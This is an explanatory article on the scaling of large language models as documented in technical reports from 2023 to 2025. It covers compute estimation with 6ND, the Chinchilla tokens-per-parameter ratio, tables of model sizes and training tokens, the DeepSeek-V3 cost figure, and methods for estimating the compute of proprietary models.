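# Scaling of large language models as described in technical reports, 2023 to 2025

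## What technical reports are and how language models are scaled

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers have improved these programs in large part by scaling them, which means building bigger models, training them on more text and using more computation. The main public record of this scaling from 2023 to 2025 is the developers' own technical reports, which describe how they built a model and how it scored on tests. Some reports give the model's size, the amount of training text and the hours of chip time, but OpenAI declined to give any of these for GPT-4 in 2023.

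According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's strongest released model as of December 2026 is Fable 5.2, OpenAI's models go up to GPT-6.2 Astra, and both companies have newer, unreleased models. The results from 2023 to 2025 therefore show how the field grew, but not what AI can do now.

### Training and its quantities

Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next word in a huge collection of text, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch to make later predictions slightly more accurate. The result, a base model, can continue a text but does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant. Post-training is all the training that follows. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) describes several rounds of it, using example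 instructions and answers and human judgments of which answer is better. Other developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely.

Pretraining took nearly all the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training. Several products can also share one base model, so a model with a new name may not have had a new pretraining run. DeepSeek built both V3 and its reasoning model R1 on the same base (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

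Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and their count, N, is the usual measure of its size. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. It is a dense model, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every piece of text. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing calculation sends each piece of text to the few experts that score highest for it. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one piece of text. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines how much arithmetic it does.

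Developers measure training text in tokens, the units that software splits text into before the model processes it. A token is often part of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a dataset of web pages with 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. At that rate, the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train the largest Llama 3 model would be about 11 trillion words, though the ratio varies with the software and the language.

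Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text. At each point the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the 2022 model Chinchilla reached a perplexity of 7.16, which corresponds to a loss of 1.97. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, remarks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that labs rarely share such figures for their leading models.

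### Compute, and where the six comes from

Training compute, C, is the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers. Anyone who knows a model's parameters and its training tokens, D, can estimate it:

C ≈ 6ND

To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum. This takes two operations per parameter, or 2N per token for a model with N parameters. In training, a backward pass through the same network then calculates how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, or 4N per token. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight coding model, attributes this to the need to compute gradients for the inputs as well as for the parameters. The two passes together take about 6N operations per token, or 6ND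 for D tokens.

The estimate closely matches published figures. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP; *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³. For the largest Llama 3 model, the estimate is 3.79 × 10²⁵, and Meta reports 3.8 × 10²⁵. For a mixture-of-experts model, N must be the number of active parameters. This gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, while using its total parameter count would give a figure 18 times too high.

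The main omission is attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones in a passage. According to Kaplan and colleagues' operation counts, attention adds a fraction S/12d to the total for a model of standard proportions. Here S is the passage's length in tokens and d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). At a width of 16,384, attention adds 4% for passages of 8,000 tokens but two-thirds for passages of 128,000. The error stays small because developers tend to train on very long passages only in a short late stage. DeepSeek spent 119,000 of its 2.788 million GPU-hours on that stage.

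### Twenty tokens per parameter

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who trains a larger model must train it on less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most of any increase in compute should go toward making the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice, training GPT-3, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher from Google's laboratory DeepMind, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on about 300 billion tokens each.

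In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. Unlike the 2020 experiments, they found that model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute should go to a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. They attributed the disagreement partly to the 2020 experiments using one training schedule for every model, which made short runs look worse than they needed to, and partly to those experiments relying on much smaller models.

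To test the claim, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher on nearly every test. Its ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became the field's rule of thumb and is the starting point for the models of 2023.

One of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used shows why a best ratio exists at all. They fitted a formula for the loss:

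L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest loss any model can reach, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is a penalty for limited model size, and the third is a penalty for limited training text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), from the research institute Epoch AI, later refitted the coefficients. With its values, Gopher's penalties are about 0.05 for size and 0.13 for text, while Chinchilla's are about 0.08 each. The total penalty is therefore about 0.18 for Gopher and 0.16 for Chinchilla, which used nearly the same compute.

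The refit mattered because the original coefficients implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the problem to fitting software that had stopped too early, and the original authors confirmed it. When fitted correctly, the third method also gives about 20 tokens per parameter.

The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is an empirical calibration, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it, and it varies with the data and the training recipe. Meta concluded from its own scaling experiments that 405 billion parameters was approximately optimal for a run with 38 tokens per parameter. The ratio is also meant only to minimize loss for a given training budget, and it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects many users may prefer a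 small model trained on far more tokens than the rule recommends. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, whereas the Chinchilla rule would have called for roughly 200 billion, according to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025).

### Kinds of document and degrees of release

Developers describe their models in several kinds of document, and the names overlap. A technical report, in the narrow sense, is a research paper that the developer publishes itself. DeepSeek's report on V3, for example, covers architecture, hardware, pretraining, post-training and tests in around fifty pages. A model card is a shorter summary in a more or less standard form, such as the one for Chinchilla that Hoffmann and colleagues put in an appendix. A system card gives much of its space to safety. The one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 covers sabotage, deception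 and testing by outsiders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, calls this document a system card in the headline and a model card in the text. People also use "technical report" loosely for all three.

The fourth kind is the launch blog post, an announcement whose numbers can differ from the paper's. Google DeepMind's (2022) post on Chinchilla gave 1.3 trillion training tokens, while the paper gives 1.4 trillion. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives 1.34 trillion, so rounding may explain part of the difference.

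How much an outsider can check depends on what the developer releases with the report. A proprietary model is available only through the developer's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, count them and run their own tests, but the training text may remain secret. A fully open model also comes with its training code and either its training data or the means to rebuild that data.

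Many people call both of the last two "open source". *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (Sapkota, Raza and Karkee, 2025) tries to separate them, and gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a model with downloadable weights but no public training data. However, it cites Llama as an example of open source in one passage and of open weights in another. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined 41 models or groups of models with downloadable weights and put only 14 in the more open group.

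The period's open-weight models begin with Llama, which Meta released in February 2023 in response to OpenAI's GPT models, according to *LLMs4All* (2025). The table lists the main families and the month each model first came out.

| Family and developer | Degree of release | Main models, 2023 to 2025 | Usual document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT (OpenAI) | Proprietary | GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-5 (August 2025) | Technical report, later system cards |
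| Gemini (Google) | Proprietary | Gemini 1.0 (December 2023), 1.5 (February 2024), 2.5 (March 2025) | Technical reports and model cards |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Proprietary | Claude 2 (July 2023), Claude 3 (March 2024), Claude 4 (May 2025) | Model cards, later system cards |
| Llama (Meta) | Open-weight | Llama (February 2023), Llama 2 (July 2023), Llama 3 (April 2024), 3.1 (July 2024), Llama 4 (April 2025) | Technical reports; blog post and model card for Llama 4 |
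| Qwen (Alibaba) | Mostly open-weight | Qwen (August 2023), Qwen2 (June 2024), Qwen2.5 (September 2024), Qwen3 (April 2025) | Technical reports |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | Open-weight | V2 (May 2024), V3 (December 2024), R1 (January 2025) | Technical reports |
| Gemma (Google) | Open-weight | Gemma (February 2024), Gemma 2 (June 2024), Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Technical reports |
| Phi (Microsoft) | Open-weight | phi-1 (June 2023), Phi-3 (April 2024), Phi-4 (December 2024) | Technical reports |
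| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | Fully open | OLMo (February 2024), OLMo 2 (November 2024), OLMo 3 (November 2025) | Technical reports |

### Why outsiders depend on the reports

Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but they mostly have to rely on what its developer publishes to learn how it was made. Anthropic wrote in 2026, introducing *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies were disclosing less than they had a year earlier.

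This directly affects forecasters. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two*, one reader tried to work out whether an Anthropic model had sped up the company's progress, using the model card of a later model, Claude Opus 4.7. In that card, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the capability scores of eight earlier models and placed Opus 4.7 about a point above it. The reader was therefore judging Anthropic's progress from scores, a selection of models and a trend line that Anthropic had itself supplied.

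Regulators have tied legal duties to training compute. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or certain other media. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, it may count as posing systemic risk, which brings further obligations, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* summarises. In one example from the guidelines, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches 6ND exactly and falls just under the lower threshold. Llama 3's largest model is well over the upper threshold, which anyone can calculate because Meta published its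 parameter and token counts. Outsiders have to estimate the training compute of a proprietary model if its developer publishes neither number.

Scientists who want to check a published result may have even less information. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla formula, they did not have the data from the original training runs. They converted a chart from the paper to a format in which software could read each dot separately, then recovered model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. This gave them 240 usable runs out of more than 400. The colour scale had 256 shades, so they could read the loss only to within about 0.01. For comparison, the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by less than 0.03 under their refitted formula.

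## Model size, training tokens and compute in open-weight reports

Many developers of open-weight models publish either the number of training tokens or the chip time, but not both. The table covers the largest model in each report, plus the smaller versions of gpt-oss (OpenAI's open-weight models of August 2025) and DeepSeek-V4. The largest model in the first Qwen report has 14 billion parameters, although Alibaba released one with 72 billion later in 2023. Kimi K2 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. B stands for billion, T for trillion and M for million. The last two columns are calculated from the earlier ones, using active parameters for mixture-of-experts models.

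| Model | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Hardware and compute, as stated | 6ND, in FLOP | Tokens per active parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1 | 65.2B | 1.4T | 2,048 A100s; 1.02M GPU-hours | 5.5 × 10²³ | 21.5 |
| Llama 2 | 70B | 2.0T | A100s; 1.72M GPU-hours | 8.4 × 10²³ | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405B | 15.6T | Up to 16,384 H100s; 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38.5 |
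| Qwen | 14B | 3T | None for pretraining | 2.5 × 10²³ | 214 |
| Qwen2 | 72B | 7T | None for pretraining | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 97 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 18T | None for pretraining | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 250 |
| Qwen3 | 235B (22B) | 36T | None for pretraining | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,636 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 67B | 2T | 300,600 H800-hours per trillion tokens (from the V2 report) | 8.0 × 10²³ | 29.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 236B (21B) | 8.1T | 172,800 H800-hours per trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 386 |
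| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B (37B) | 14.8T | 2,048 H800s; 2.79M GPU-hours | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 1T (32B) | 15.5T | H800s; no GPU-hours | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 484 |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 14T | 6,144 of Google's TPU chips; no chip-hours | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 519 |
| OLMo 2 | 32B | 6T | H100s; training logs released | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 188 |
| OLMo 3 | 32B | 6.1T | 1,024 H100s for about 56 days | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 191 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B (5.1B) | Not given | H100s; 2.1M GPU-hours | Unknown | Unknown |
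| gpt-oss-20b | 21B (3.6B) | Not given | H100s; "almost 10x fewer" hours | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B (13B) | 32T | None in the abstract or introduction | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2,462 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T (49B) | 33T | None in the abstract or introduction | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 673 |

Meta published GPU-hours for every size of Llama 1 and Llama 2 in tables of carbon emissions (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*; Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). The Llama 2 paper gives 2.0 trillion training tokens for that model, but Meta's later paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, gives 1.8 trillion.

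Alibaba's Qwen reports give token counts but not training hours, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 2.1 million H100-hours for the larger model but no token count. A comparison table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) therefore leaves its token count blank. The hours alone don't give a reliable estimate. If OpenAI's chips had run at the speed of Meta's, about 400 trillion operations per second, 2.1 million hours would have covered 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train 5.1 billion active parameters on 99 trillion tokens. That is nearly three times the highest count in the table. More likely, the chips ran much slower or spent much of the time on reinforcement learning. The smaller model has 71% as many active parameters but took about a tenth of the H100-hours, so the two models probably differed in training as well as in size.

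### Llama 3.1 405B

The match between 6ND and Meta's reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is weak evidence that the figure is accurate, because Meta may well have used the same formula to calculate it. A better check would be to estimate the compute from the chips used in training.

Meta reports that each H100 ran at 380 to 430 trillion operations per second during pretraining, or 38% to 43% of the chip's maximum in 16-bit arithmetic. This percentage, called model FLOPs utilisation, is the arithmetic the model strictly needs divided by what the chips could have done in the same time. Chips fall short of their maximum mainly because they wait for data from memory or from one another.

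At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, the run would take 26 million GPU-hours, or 67 days on 16,384 GPUs. The true figure must be somewhat higher, since this assumes the GPUs never stopped. Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek reported both training tokens and GPU hours for V3, so readers can compare the two. Only the 2.664 million GPU hours spent on pretraining belong in the comparison.

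6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP

2.664 million hours × 3,600 ≈ 9.59 × 10⁹ chip-seconds

3.29 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.59 × 10⁹ ≈ 343 trillion FLOP per second per chip

The H800's maximum in 16-bit arithmetic is about 989 trillion operations per second, so the implied utilisation is 35%. DeepSeek's engineers later published their own measurement. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, give 385 trillion operations per second, or 39%. (They also give 432 trillion, or 44%, under a convention that counts attention between each token and the tokens after it, which the model doesn't use.)

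Most of the gap between 343 and 385 trillion FLOP per second comes from the attention arithmetic that 6ND leaves out. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 on sequences of 4,096 tokens takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion under 6ND (6 × 37 billion). Their estimate raises the implied speed to 386 trillion, almost exactly the 385 trillion they measured. Their throughput of 273 billion tokens a day also fits, since 14.8 trillion tokens would then take 54 days on 2,048 chips, or 2.67 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek wrote both papers, so this shows that its figures are consistent but doesn't independently confirm them, although it would take some care to invent figures that agree this closely.

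The percentages are harder to interpret than the speeds, because DeepSeek did most of V3's large matrix multiplications in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says FP8 theoretically doubles the speed, so V3's utilisation is about 39% of the chip's 16-bit maximum but only about 20% of its 8-bit maximum. Neither percentage is quite right, since DeepSeek kept attention and several other sensitive steps in higher precision. Estimating compute from chip-hours alone requires guessing both the number format and the utilisation, and the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

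*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a general formula for training compute to estimate that DeepSeek-V3 needed 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, around 10% below what DeepSeek reported. It concluded that DeepSeek's design does not "somehow evade previous scaling laws".

### More text for each parameter

Token counts rose faster than active parameters in nearly every family. From Llama 1 to Llama 3.1, Meta's largest model grew 6.2-fold and its training text 11-fold. DeepSeek's active parameter count fell from 67 billion in its first model to 37 billion in V3, while its token count rose 7.4-fold. V4-Pro used 2.2 times as many tokens as V3 and had 1.3 times as many active parameters. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo models are an exception, since both generations were trained on about 6 trillion tokens.

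As a result, open-weight training compute did not rise steadily. Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, still has the largest 6ND estimate in the table. The estimate for the flagship model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is about a quarter as large. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to the reference list of *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). It would need 61 trillion training tokens to match Llama 3.1 405B's estimated compute.

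The ratio of training tokens to parameters has risen far above Chinchilla's 20. The trend is clearest in dense models, where there is no doubt about which parameters to count. Llama 1's largest model was close to Chinchilla's ratio, at 21.5. Alibaba raised the ratio from 97 in Qwen2 to 250 in Qwen2.5 while keeping the model at 72 billion parameters. Among small models, the ratio rose from 149 for the smallest Llama 1 to 286 for the smallest Llama 2 and 1,875 for Llama 3 8B. *LLaMA* had already reported that its 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

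Llama 3.1 405B has a much lower ratio, 38.5 tokens per parameter. From its scaling experiments, Meta estimated an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, a ratio of 41. However, Meta's published formula for the optimal number of tokens, 0.29 × C^0.53, gives 10.5 trillion at its compute budget C, and rounding in the two coefficients is too small to explain the difference.

For mixture-of-experts models, the ratio of tokens to parameters depends heavily on whether active or total parameters are counted. V3 has 400 tokens per active parameter but 22 per total parameter, and V4-Pro has 673 and 21. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* used total parameters and so found V3 close to the Chinchilla rule of about 20. The active count is the right one for compute, but it probably exaggerates how far these models are from the optimum, because a model can also store knowledge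 in experts that are idle for a given token. Qwen3 and V4-Flash are well above 20 on either count, at 153 and 113 tokens per total parameter.

Against the trend, the South Korean company SKT later trained A.X K2, with 33 billion active parameters, on fewer tokens than its predecessor, about 8.5 trillion compared with roughly 10 trillion. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) nevertheless records gains of more than 30 percentage points on some benchmarks and attributes them to better data processing.

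### The move to mixture-of-experts

In 2024 Meta chose a dense design for Llama 3 over a mixture of experts to keep training stable. Most large open-weight models since then have been mixtures of experts, including Qwen3's flagship, Kimi K2, gpt-oss and GLM-4.5 (355 billion parameters, 32 billion active). These models have also become sparser, using a smaller share of their parameters for each token: 8.9% in DeepSeek-V2, 5.5% in V3 and 3.1% in V4-Pro. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), whose later versions cover 2026, reports that Moonshot kept K2's design, with 3.2% of parameters active, for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 stayed dense, but they are much smaller.

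DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed per training token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 394 billion for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. V4-Flash, one of DeepSeek's newest models, has a 6ND estimate of training compute about a quarter lower than V3's, yet it outperforms V3.2, which is the same size as V3, on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks for base models.

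Meta's worry about stability had some basis. DeepSeek pretrained V3 without having to return to an earlier checkpoint, but it had notable trouble with V4. The loss sometimes spiked, and the engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. Part of their remedy was to choose the experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters. This made training about 20% slower while it was on, so they used it only after a spike.

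### Where the arithmetic breaks

The formula 6ND estimates the compute used in one uninterrupted pass of pretraining. In 2023 that was nearly all the compute used to train a model, but its share has fallen with each generation.

Reinforcement learning is the most obvious omission. The model generates attempts and then trains on them, which takes about 2N operations per token for generation and up to 6N more for training. D includes none of these tokens. Generation is also slow for the amount of arithmetic involved. As Zhao and colleagues explain, when a model generates one token at a time, the hardware spends most of its time waiting for memory, so GPU-hours rise faster than FLOP.

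DeepSeek-V3.2 has the same total and active parameters as V3, so applying 6ND to V3's token count would show no growth in training compute. However, DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that the model performs comparably to GPT-5, and gives more post-training compute as one reason. The Allen Institute for AI gives more specific figures in *Olmo 3* (2025). After releasing its OLMo 3 reasoning model, it continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make OLMo 3.1. This took 113,000 GPU-hours, adding 8% to the total up to that point.

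Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, uses compute that an estimate based on the student's parameters and training tokens leaves out. Google used it in pretraining Gemma 3. If the student has N parameters and a teacher ten times its size processes every training token, the teacher adds 20N operations per token to the student's 6N, making the total more than four times the estimate. In post-training V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics or coding, with its own example answers and reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. An estimate based on V4's 33 trillion tokens includes none of the specialists' training.

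Generating synthetic training text also takes compute. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a fully open family of models, the largest with 23 billion active parameters, pretrained on 22 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion were synthetic. Pretraining the largest model takes about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. Generating 10 trillion tokens with a model of 32 billion active parameters would take another 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 21% more. With a dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, it would take 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well over twice as much as pretraining. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of the compute the developers used, but they show that the generator's size matters as much as the number of tokens.

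The Llama 1 report is one of the few that make it possible to estimate how much compute went to work other than the final training runs. Meta estimated that it used 2,048 A100s for about five months to develop the models, consuming 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity. The final runs for all four sizes account for 777 megawatt-hours, or 29%. The rest presumably went to experiments, failed attempts and idle time. Meta's total corresponds to about four months of continuous running at the power it assumed, so either the chips were idle for part of the period or the five months was a rough figure. If the same proportion held at other developers, which nobody outside the companies can check, a developer's total compute would be more than three times that of its final runs.

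### The $5.576 million figure

DeepSeek calculated V3's reported cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so the dollar figure adds no information to the GPU-hour count. Its report calls the result "our total training costs", but the next sentence limits it to the official training run, excluding earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of buying a cluster rather than renting one.

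The same report describes some of the excluded work. To test 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained models of two sizes on about a trillion tokens and compared each with a 16-bit version. The larger model was similar to DeepSeek-V2. With 21 billion active parameters, it takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train once, so its 8-bit and 16-bit runs together would add about 8% to V3's pretraining compute. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU-hours listed for V3's post-training are too few to include training that model.

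Many readers took the figure as the cost of creating the model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written within weeks of R1's release, describes V3 as apparently trained for about $5.6 million, "1/50th of the costs of other comparable models". The comparison is valid only if the other figures cover the same things. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight run of the same year, took 26 million GPU hours, which would have cost about $53 million at the same rate of $2 an hour. By this measure, V3 cost roughly a tenth as much.

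The saving in chip hours is still large, and the published numbers explain most of it. DeepSeek and Meta got similar speeds from each chip, about 386 trillion and 400 trillion operations per second respectively. V3 needed far less arithmetic because it uses 37 billion parameters per token, compared with 405 billion for Meta's model. DeepSeek's 8-bit format and communication software helped it maintain that speed even though V3's design requires a lot of time for moving data between chips. On this evidence, the reported hours are plausible, although some critics thought them impossibly low. The $5.6 million figure would not cover the cost of a laboratory like DeepSeek.

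Cost estimates also depend on the assumed rental price. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* came within about 10% of DeepSeek's GPU-hours, but its cost estimate of $2.9 million was around half of DeepSeek's because it assumed a lower price for computation.

A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* added the cost of training R1. DeepSeek ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Creating example answers took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. This covers turning V3's base model into a reasoning model, but not training the base model or running preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips. The total is still 29 times the GPU-hours that DeepSeek listed for V3's post-training.

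The OLMo 3 report cites DeepSeek's $5.576 million as an example of the usual single dollar figure and gives elapsed time instead. It counts 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, including at least a day lost to instability during reinforcement learning. On 1,024 GPUs this comes to 1.38 million GPU-hours, or $2.75 million at $2 an hour. Over all of that time, the 6ND estimate implies 24% utilisation, compared with 35% for V3. The OLMo figure is lower partly because it includes post-training and delays, which DeepSeek's pretraining hours leave out. *Buy versus Build an LLM*, which is meant to help governments decide whether to train their own models, lists the same hours and cost under OLMo 3.1, but omits the additional 21 days of reinforcement learning that produced that version.

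## Model size and compute in proprietary reports, and how outsiders estimate them

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so outsiders can't count the parameters. Since 2023 the three companies have published very little about the size of these models or the compute used to train them, so outsiders have estimated both. In December 2026 Anthropic said that the public estimates for its own models had typically been too high.

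### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) set the pattern for proprietary reports. It describes GPT-4 as a Transformer pretrained to predict the next token and then tuned using human feedback, but gives "no further details" about the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", and said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness. Three years earlier, it had published GPT-3's parameter count, number of training tokens and training compute.

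Labs have a clear competitive reason to withhold model size and training compute, since a rival could learn from these numbers which designs are worth copying. It is less clear how a parameter count alone would help someone misuse a model. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news story, gives only competition as the usual reason labs keep their training compute secret.

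Google and Anthropic withheld mostly the same figures but gave some hints. The table covers OpenAI's report, Google's reports on PaLM 2 (2023) and on Gemini 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5 (2023 to 2025), and Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 (2024) and system card for Claude 4 (2025). Google connects its TPU chips in large groups called pods.

| Model | Architecture | Hints about size or compute | Hardware |
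| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Transformer | OpenAI predicted some results from runs with at most a thousandth of the compute | Not given |
| PaLM 2 | Transformer | Largest model "significantly smaller" than the largest PaLM, with more training compute | TPU v4 |
| Gemini 1.0 | Transformer | Nano versions have 1.8B and 3.25B parameters; no figure for Pro or Ultra | TPU v4 and v5e; Ultra trained across several data centers |
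| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mixture of experts | Similar to 1.0 Ultra in quality, with significantly less training compute | Several 4,096-chip pods of TPU v4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Mixture of experts | None | Several 8,960-chip pods of TPU v5p |
| Claude 3 | Not given | None | Amazon and Google cloud hardware |
| Claude 4 | Not given | None | Not given |

Some of the hints limit the possible model sizes and token counts. The original PaLM had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, which gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A smaller model that took more compute must have processed more than 780 billion tokens. Google also wrote that it followed Hoffmann and colleagues in choosing the token counts for its largest Gemini 1.0 models. If that meant 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters took about 120N² FLOP, so outsiders could calculate its size from its training compute. A run of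 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would imply about 650 billion parameters.

The Gemini 2.5 report comes closest to allowing a full estimate of training compute. Google reports using "several" pods of TPU v5p chips, which means at least two pods, or 17,920 chips. Each chip can do at most 459 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so two pods would do about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP a day, assuming 40% utilisation. Google did not say how many days the training took. Anthropic's Claude 4 card has a short passage on the company's carbon footprint but, unlike Meta's carbon tables for Llama, gives no energy use or chip-hours for either model.

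### Counting operations from leaked sizes

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute (C) from leaked counts of its parameters (N) and training tokens (D), using the formula C ≈ 6ND. CNBC reported in May 2023, from internal Google documents, that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens. That implies about 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly three times as much as PaLM. The leaked figures are consistent with Google's statements that the largest PaLM 2 model is smaller than the largest PaLM model but used more training compute.

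In the best-known leak, the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported in July 2023 that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts with about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, counting repeated text. These figures imply training compute of about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI has not confirmed them.

In *Estimation*, the guide to the methods behind its database of AI models, Epoch AI prefers to estimate compute by counting operations rather than from hardware, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation. When a paper describes every layer of a network, Epoch can also calculate the parameter count. It gets 210 million for the original 2017 Transformer, close to the 213 million its inventors reported. The GPT, Gemini and Claude documents don't give enough detail for this calculation.

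### Chips, time and speed

The second method needs no information about the model:

C = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

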